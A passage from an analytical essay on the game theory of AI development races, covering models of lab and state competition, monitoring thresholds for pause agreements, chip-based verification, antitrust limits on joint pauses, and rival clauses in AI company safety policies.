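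The common rule almost stops capability research, and a voluntary promise to follow it would not last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. One laboratory also cannot achieve much by holding back alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. In the model, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's chosen values lie exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown may not influence the rivals at all.

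Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. If all three laboratories in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also race faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent.

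If each laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule. They would share the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of any danger that its research added. This is consistent with the earlier result by Armstrong and his co-authors that openness can increase risk, because in their model competitors learn how far ahead their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' work. Real open-source releases fall short of Gan's ideal because laboratories publish after a delay, which restores part of the head start, and keep some research private.

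Gan's figures depend on strong assumptions. He sets the contest's sensitivity so that three racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability, so the 18 months are an input, not a prediction. The laboratories choose one level of spending for the whole period and cannot react if a rival pulls ahead. Their safety effort is fixed, and they earn nothing from customers during that time. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose 50 percent.

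The contest's share of the extra risk is also uncertain. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, almost as low as under the common rule. But if each laboratory first had to take into account all the danger it creates, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest could then lower it by only another 27 points. The direction of these results seems more reliable than their size. Laboratories have more reason to race when there are several of them than when there are two, and a limit that binds only one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a limit that binds them all.

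### Companies within countries

If companies want to leave an agreement, their government can make the common rule a law. FAO notes that courts can enforce contracts between firms, although many countries forbid cartels, but cannot force a state to accept a punishment. The government that makes the law still faces a rival state with its own racing option. AI companies therefore negotiate limits within a country, while governments negotiate with each other.

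When the rival in the two-country running example is racing, the home country gets 1.0 by racing too and 0.6 if its laboratories hold back completely. Its government would therefore reject a domestic agreement to stop, even if all its companies wanted one.

It might still accept a partial slowdown. Let p be the catastrophe probability under the domestic agreement and s the country's share of control, and suppose that development still costs 0.8. The slowdown leaves the country no worse off if

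(1 − p)(1 + 4s) − 0.8 ≥ 1.0.

If the slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 30 percent, the country's share of control can fall from 50 percent to about 39 percent. If it lowers the probability only to 35 percent, the share can fall only to 44 percent. A domestic agreement can therefore require more when the country's own laboratories cause much of the danger and the rival is too far behind to gain much from the delay.

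Gan's model gives an idea of how much such a limit raises the risk of catastrophe. If the government allows the common rule to delay development by at most 12 months, about as much time as the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain alone, the best rule stretches the period from 18 to 30 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Without the limit, the best rule would lower it to 6 percent. Even the 47 percent estimate may be too optimistic, because the model leaves out foreign laboratories and the danger they create.

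A foreign rival also weakens the case for publishing everything. Open publication removes the competition between domestic laboratories but gives their findings to laboratories abroad. Gan notes that to share findings only among its own companies, a country would have to restrict foreign access.

A domestic slowdown can also affect the terms of an international agreement. In the example where the home country's share falls to 39 percent and the risk to 30 percent, its payoff from racing stays at 1.0, but the rival's rises from 1.0 to 1.6. If the two governments then divided the 5.0 from a mutual pause by Nash's rule, the home country would get 2.2 instead of 2.5. Its government may therefore want to negotiate with the rival before slowing its own companies down.

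A government needs some control over its AI companies before it can promise other governments anything. If one company can ignore an agreed limit, a rival government has reason to treat the whole country as still racing, and to race as well.

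## Keeping to an agreement when racing stays possible

A country that signs an AI safety agreement keeps its chips and researchers, so it can start racing again at any time. Joining requires only that C be at least R, but a member that could race in secret compares C with T. In the running example, the country gains 1.5 by signing and could gain another 0.7 by cheating.

Monitoring can remove the temptation to cheat if cheating leads back to the race often enough. But members will not pay more for monitoring than the agreement is worth to them. Gan works out both limits in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

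### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Gan's game has five steps:

1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race and get 1.0.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret, without knowing what the other has chosen.
4. If one country advances in secret, inspectors may find its programme. A finding helps only if it comes within the *response window*, the time the other country has before the secret advance becomes decisive.
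5. After a timely finding, the other country chooses whether to restart its own programme. If it restarts, both get R. If it keeps waiting, or if the finding comes too late, the cheater gets T and the other country gets S.

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings inspectors would make each month if a secret programme existed. At m = 0.05, they would take 20 months on average to make their first finding. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

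The last step comes first in the reasoning. A country that learns of a secret programme gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. A country thinking of cheating can therefore expect T if inspectors miss its programme and R if they find it in time. The fee for monitoring drops out of the comparison, because both countries have already paid it. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

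C ≥ T − (chance of detection) × (T − R),

which means that the chance of detection has to be at least

(T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32 percent.

At the start of the pause, the window in Gan's example is 12 months. Setting 1 − e^(−mw) equal to 32 percent and solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m = ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / 12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month.

The upper limit comes from the participation condition. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country, another illustrative value. A country will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so

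m ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month.

The agreement can work at any level of monitoring between these two limits, and both countries prefer the cheapest. At that level, 0.032, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and is left with 1.64. Monitoring uses up more than half of what the two countries gain by not racing.

With the minimum level of monitoring, a country is no better off on average if it cheats, but this deterrence is quite weak. Inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. To keep its rival's chance of success below 10 percent, a government would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Even at the upper limit of what they would pay for, the chance of timely detection is only 49 percent. Monitoring also can't rule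 out mutual suspicion, and if each signatory expects the other to cheat, both do better by racing.

### Whether anyone acts on a finding

The calculation assumes that a finding always leads to a restart. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute strongly sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the process. By this account, the United States keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped.

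If the other country restarts after only some findings, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response has to reach 32 percent to deter cheating. With the most monitoring that members would pay for, the chance of detection is 49 percent, so that country has to respond at least 65 percent of the time. If a cheater expected its partner to respond only half the time, no level of monitoring that members would pay for would deter it.

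A very dangerous race can also mean that the threat to restart racing isn't credible. If a race carried a risk of more than 53 percent instead of 40, with a lone racer's risk still at 20 percent, a country that discovered a secret programme would do better to keep waiting than to join in. The agreement would then have no penalty for cheating, because of the same danger that makes countries want to sign it.

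This problem arises when Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those from his own simulation, where a full-speed race carries an 80 percent risk. At first, racing is too dangerous for the leader's threat to restart to be credible, so no amount of monitoring works. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, for a reason explained below. For the agreement to survive the first six months, the parties need a reason to comply other than fear of a restart.

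### A better racing option weakens compliance twice

When R is higher, the agreement adds less to what members could get without it, so they have less to spend on monitoring. A cheater whose programme is discovered also loses less, because its payoff falls back only to R. The table shows both effects for one member, with C at 2.5, T at 3.2 and the window at 12 months.

| R | Gain from the agreement | Chance of detection needed | Least monitoring that deters | Most the member will pay for |
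|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 1.20 | 1.30 | 35% | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| 1.48 | 1.02 | 41% | 0.044 | 0.038 |
| 2.24 | 0.26 | 73% | 0.109 | 0.010 |

The last two rows show the leaders from the earlier discussion of acceptable risk, who expect 70 percent of the control in a race but would get only half under the agreement. Both would sign if they could trust everyone to comply, but neither would pay for enough monitoring to ensure its own compliance. With these payoffs, the limits cross when R reaches about 1.4, far below the 2.5 at which a member would refuse to sign even if monitoring were free.

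Giving the leader a larger share removes its incentive to cheat but makes the follower harder to deter. If A also gets 70 percent of the control under the agreement, its payoff is 3.22, slightly more than it could get by cheating. B gets only 1.78 and could still get 3.2 by cheating. Deterring B takes 0.063 findings a month, but B would pay for at most 0.047. Nash's division, which gives A about 63 percent, is narrowly workable because deterring B then takes 0.048 findings a month and B would pay for up to 0.056. A follower with a poor fallback payoff may accept harsh terms and still be the member most likely to break them.

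### Why the response window shrinks

Gan takes the 12-month window from a separate model of how fast a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader, and the rest from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

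During a pause, neither country trains more capable models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The later a secret programme starts, the more computing power it has from its first day and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The shorter that time, the more monitoring it takes to find the programme before it catches up.

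| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but each country would be left with 0.70 and would rather race for 1.0. The agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months, and the window falls below that at month 18.9. A fixed inspection standard fails in a similar way, because inspectors who can find a secret programme within ten months are quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

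Either of two changes would extend the agreement beyond month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last through month 31.8. The game stops applying then because the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, not because deterrence fails. The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk associated with a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that reduction raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. If monitoring cost twice as much, however, no agreement would be possible even at the start. A two-month delay between finding a secret programme and restarting would bring the agreement's end forward to month 10.9. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, would have the United States and China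 pause for five years.

The most doubtful assumption behind these dates is that a temporary lead is decisive. Gan gives the follower the full payoff T as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses to a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower therefore has a real reason to cheat only if it can use its short lead for something lasting, such as an attack or a coerced concession. If all that matters is who reaches that level of AI first, the follower has much less to gain by cheating, and the agreement could last longer.

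Other assumptions favor the agreement. Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last workable date moves to month 12.4. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Because growth in computing power shortens the window, a limit on new chips would slow that shortening but would add one more thing to inspect.

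The exact dates are not very reliable, because the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented and inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. The argument that a stable capability gap can hide a growing ability to break out of the agreement is much more reliable, because it assumes only that both sides keep accumulating computing power while they pause.

### Pacing without a binding agreement

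In Gan's model, countries accept terms and pay inspectors. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two profit-seeking firms would hold back without any agreement, because each expects that speeding up would start a race. Each firm can change its speed at any moment and sees the other's. Full speed is 1, and firms that hold back, or "pace", move at g, the speed at which safety knowledge grows, which is between 0 and 1. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, where α > β.

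If both firms race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − g, and its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Against this stands the hazard of disaster, which rises as the firms get further ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh condense it into an *effective hazard*, λ, the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth exactly as much as the real, rising one. Pacing can be an equilibrium if

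λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The calculation changes for a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. Slowing down then costs it the whole of (1 − g)α in growth, because the rival's progress eats into its profits anyway. Racing is therefore an equilibrium as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

These two thresholds put exact boundaries on the low, intermediate and high levels of risk mentioned earlier.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
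|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the thresholds | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. Firms that start level with safety knowledge and with each other each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace forever and 0.34 if both race forever, so both would rather pace. Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival is certain to keep racing. The leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down alone leaves the leader worse off, even though it would much prefer that both firms slow down. As in a trust dilemma, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

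The prospect of a race can also work as a threat. Suppose both firms pace as long as neither has ever departed from pacing, and race forever once either does. If the hazard is low enough for racing to be a believable response, this arrangement holds exactly when each firm values pacing (C) at least as much as mutual racing (R) at every level of capability they will reach. The temptation T does not matter when detection is instant and free, because the rival sees a departure immediately and the firm that speeds up never has time to race alone. Firms will therefore keep any agreement that is worth joining.

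AI laboratories often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard and the same values as in the illustration, the longest tolerable lag is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Above the upper threshold, pacing survives any lag, because disaster would probably strike before the firm had benefited from its secret lead. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails even if firms see each other's progress immediately.

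Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems. An evaluator who reports a new model before its release shortens the lag. Faster safety research also helps, because pacing firms then give up less growth. At a constant hazard, raising g from one half to three quarters halves both thresholds.

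Their result is more hopeful than Gan's partly because their race has no finish line. Profits keep growing with capability, and a firm that falls behind still earns money, so a head start is never worth as much as sole strategic control is in Gan's game. Their model may describe companies competing for customers better than Gan's does, but it is a poor description of governments that expect the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power.

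### The odds at which defection pays

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers agreements that use the AI chips themselves to verify or enforce compliance. Each chip would contain a secure processor that could prove to outsiders what the owner had used the chip for, or block forbidden computations.

To see whether such an agreement would be stable, Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual compliance at 1. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If one side defects, the other notices sooner or later and a race begins. Let x be the risk of catastrophe in that race and p the defector's chance of winning it if there is no catastrophe. Each side complies if

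W × (1 − x) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and x at 10 percent, defecting would make sense for a state only if p were above 0.74, or odds of nearly three to one. Aarne and Petrie think chip-based verification could expose a violation quickly enough to keep the odds closer to even.

This threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (W = 2), it drops to 0.56, and a fairly small head start would be enough to tempt a state. With the same W, a catastrophe risk of one third raises it to 0.75. Once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5, no odds of winning justify defection. (The paper gives this level as 1/W, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/W.) Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to extinction. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, roughly the value of survival without control in the running example,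 the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.65.

Defection is more tempting in Gan's game than in Aarne and Petrie's because a cheater whom inspectors miss never faces a race, while Aarne and Petrie's defector always does. If a defector in the running example had to win a race with a 40 percent risk, even certain victory would be worth only 2.2, less than the 2.5 from complying. The temptation to defect therefore depends heavily on whether a secret programme could finish before anyone noticed or would only get a head start.

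Aarne and Petrie apply the same inequality to the decision to join, with a higher chance of winning (p) for a state already ahead. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would still join if W were 1.5 and it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent. If the leader would not join, the laggard could offer it better terms.

Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of using the chips. Under a verification agreement, the chips only report on their use, so a state can break the rules at any time, but its rival can respond just as quickly. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work. If one state finds a way around the block, its rival's chips would remain restricted, perhaps for months. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification agreements to be more stable. If one did collapse, however, it would do so suddenly, because both sides would have large stocks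 of unrestricted chips ready to use.

### When monitoring threatens security

So far, more monitoring has cost members only money. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the greater harm is usually to security. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but the same transparency can expose the state to attack. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which introduces a seminar by Vaynman, information collected to check compliance can also reveal other military capabilities or targets. When no level of monitoring can show compliance without exposing the state to attack, the rivals keep arming, although both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides may arm.

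An inspector in an AI data centre might learn which models the armed forces use, how the site is protected and where to strike it. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this danger. In his example, each country has a margin of 0.64 at the start of the pause, after subtracting the resources used by the least monitoring that deters violations. A country would refuse to sign if inspections damaged its security by more than that. The margin shrinks to 0.30 after a year and 0.04 after 18 months, as the required monitoring grows. Even a small loss of security would therefore end the agreement well before month 18.9.

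Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence is unusually well suited to arms control. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which argues that technologies with both civilian and military uses are easiest to control when inspectors can readily tell the two uses apart and the technology is not closely integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, so monitoring them would reveal nothing that rivals could not already find out. States could also keep their largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would have no reason to visit the military computers. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to accept some exposure because they consider the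 race so dangerous.

This reply works better for a ban on superintelligence than for a slowdown of all frontier AI. The models a pacing agreement would cover are already in wide commercial use, and companies train and serve them on the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms let them train on much smaller clusters.

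How much transparency a state will tolerate may also depend as much on politics as on the weapon's technology. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

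Aarne and Petrie propose a more technical solution. Their chips could prove that an owner had not trained a forbidden model, and would reveal nothing else about the owner's work. The owner would always know what it was disclosing. This would answer much of the objection, but only if both sides trusted the chips, and each would suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. For rivals that cannot agree on a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in every device, one made by each bloc, and having the device lock whenever their outputs differ.

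Inspectors would still have to check that the chips left the factory as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000. If a state put 1,000 doctored chips into the supply, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. That is about twice the detection rate that deterrence requires in Gan's example, provided that the inspectors can recognise a doctored chip. The method would not detect chips made in an undeclared factory.

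## When a stated commitment changes the value of racing

A company that promises to slow down can still race, just as a country can after signing an agreement. If the company cares only about its own payoff, the promise affects its decision only if the company would lose something by breaking it. Let L be everything the company would lose by racing after promising not to, such as fines, customers, employees or trust. Racing against a rival that also races is then worth R − L instead of R. If L is zero, the promise does not change the acceptable range, the terms or the temptation to cheat, and the racing option alone limits what the parties can agree on.

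### How costly a broken promise has to be

If breaking its promise lowers the leader's payoff from racing by 0.48, from 1.48 to 1.00, racing is worth only as much to it as to a party that expects an even race. The leader would then accept a consortium with a catastrophe probability of 1.0 to 66 percent, instead of 1.4 to 49 percent. Under Nash's rule, its share of the 5.0 from a mutual pause would also fall from 2.98 to 2.74, so a leader has a reason not to make such a promise before the talks.

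The wording of the promise matters as much as the penalty. An unconditional promise binds the company whatever its rivals do, while a *rival clause* releases it if they race. The table shows A's payoffs in the running example with two equal companies and an L of 0.8.

| A's choice and promise | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races, no promise | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| A races, unconditional promise | 0.2 | 2.4 |
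| A races, promise with a rival clause | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| A holds back | 0.6 | 2.5 |

If A makes an unconditional promise, it does better to hold back whatever B does, so B can race alone for 3.2 and leave A with 0.6. With a rival clause, A still races if B does, but it prefers to hold back if B holds back. If both companies make this promise, their prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, although each would hold back only if it were at least 80 percent sure that the other would too. A promise with a rival clause therefore still helps with compliance, but the clause leaves R unchanged, so it doesn't make anyone more willing to sign.

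Two things can make L smaller than it looks. A company that races in secret incurs the penalty only if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent, L has to exceed 2.8 to outweigh the 0.7 that A gains by racing alone, and 2.8 is more than the whole agreement is worth. A company may also be able to rewrite its promise before it races, in which case L is only what it loses by rewriting the promise.

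### Who would impose the penalty

Legal penalties are strongest when the law requires the restraint itself. If a law only requires a company to follow its own published policy, the company can avoid the penalty by changing the policy first. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company noted that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Those are the practices it could most easily drop.

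Employees and customers can also penalize a company for breaking a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence while it raises their standards. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that his method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Amodei's evidence is anecdotal and comes from an interested party, but it describes a real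 penalty, since a laboratory that loses researchers develops more slowly.

Outside auditors raise the chance that someone discovers a breach, but they rarely impose a penalty. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a third party checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. If such measures raised the chance of exposure from 25 to 50 percent, the L needed to deter secret racing would fall from 2.8 to 1.4.

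### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

Rival companies could also write a penalty into a contract, but competition law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that they condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the justification. A joint pause looks like such an agreement. Even a court that did weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

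A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk grows with each feature that would make a joint pause hold. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. He considers it more defensible for each company to contract separately with a shared auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses. However, one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

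In the running example, this legal risk lowers C. A company that expects an even race gains 1.5 from the agreement, so it could tolerate a good deal of risk. The optimistic leader with a racing payoff of 2.24 gains only 0.26, so even a modest chance of years in court and triple damages could deter it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that they say when they would weigh the merits of a safety pause. Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term.

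### Promises that carry no penalty

Rivals can also learn something about a company's values from a promise. Suppose that A would lose 10 in a catastrophe, on top of everything it had. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 to A and racing alone 1.2, so B could safely hold back if it knew A's values. But A's promise alone is not enough to show B those values, because a company that cared only about profit would make the same promise so that it could race alone for 3.2 while B held back.

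A large sacrifice is better evidence. If B holds back only when it trusts A, the profit-seeking company gains 2.2 by winning B's trust, the difference between racing alone and racing against B. The company that dreads a catastrophe gains 4.5, because a race is worth −3.0 to it. A sacrifice of between 2.2 and 4.5 would therefore distinguish the two. That is a lot to give up, close to or above the 2.5 that an ordinary member gets from the agreement. A brief pause is a far smaller sacrifice and correspondingly weak evidence.

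Words alone can still matter when both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A public call to slow down can then make pacing a *focal point*, a course of action that each party chooses because it expects the others to choose it. In the trust dilemma where a lone racer is as dangerous as two, a party will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. A call that raised its confidence from 60 to 70 percent would therefore change its decision. However, even a party that plans to race has a reason to join the call, because its payoff is 2.2 instead of 1.0 if its rival holds back.

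The open letter of March 2023 shows how weak a call for a pause can be. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### A model of promises with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises that others can enforce. Two developers race for a prize over about 100 rounds. In the main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and saves the cost of precautions, but it also carries a risk, p, of a disaster that wipes out all of the unsafe developer's gains.

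The prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter. Let s be the speed of unsafe development. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p, so both are better off with safety if

p > 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent.

An unsafe developer that faces a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half. Developers in the model copy whatever has earned others the most, and in a large population safety tends to win out only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires

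p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent.

Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off with safety, but unsafe development spreads.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to develop safely. If one breaks the promise, the other can slow it down, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution can do so. A developer that refuses to promise may take risks without punishment. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to promise and take risks do best. At intermediate levels, the most successful developers promise safety, punish those who break their word, and develop unsafely against anyone who will not promise. When the risk is high, developers choose safety without a promise. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers that promise and then cheat survive.

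These results support the penalty account, and the strategy that succeeds in the middle range contains a rival clause. Han and colleagues also find that punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised to avoid it, suppresses useful risk-taking when p is low. That conclusion is less convincing for frontier AI, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster harmed everyone, a developer that refused to promise would also endanger others.

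### Rival clauses in company policies

Anthropic has moved from an unconditional promise to one with clauses about its rivals. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still, in its own words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

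Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. None of these commitments requires a delay if the race is close and one rival is careless.

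Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps all three. It also recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but acknowledges that this had not yet happened. The company therefore gave up its unconditional promise before keeping it had this effect, as one would expect from the payoffs in the table. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but it would have had that freedom without any policy.

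The change brought criticism. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a rather negative first reaction but notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi saw the February rewrite as a company "giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred an open admission to a silent breach. Investors do not seem to have minded much. Nine months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Nobody knows how much it would have raised with the old promise in place.

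OpenAI's rival clause concerns safeguards rather than pace. When it updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that April. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Because OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, customers and staff would learn of the change, which preserves some of L.

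In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise. If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would apply when OpenAI was behind and trusted the leader, which is when racing is worth least. In the running example, a laggard that expects 30 percent of the control gets 0.52 from a race and 0.6 by holding back alone, so it would lose nothing by keeping such a promise.

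### When nobody knows whether a promise can be kept

A company may also break a safety promise because it turns out to be impossible to keep. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that promises that one laboratory's monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will come more than 12 months late. The 12 months stand for the lead over a rival. A company that promises safety and also wants to stay ahead faces the same conflict.

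In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research. The laboratory has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all its computing power goes into safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline is month 30. The laboratory can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, the halvings take more than 34 months, and the laboratory has to exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

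Nobody has measured this productivity. A penalty for failure would not speed up the research, although it might discourage a company from promising too much. Anthropic's clause on its lead settles the conflict in advance, since the duty to delay ends when the lead does. A company could instead promise something it controls, such as how it divides its computing power. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The company could always keep that promise, and outsiders could check it if they could see how the company used its chips, but the danger would then depend on how well the research went.

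### The pauses of 2026

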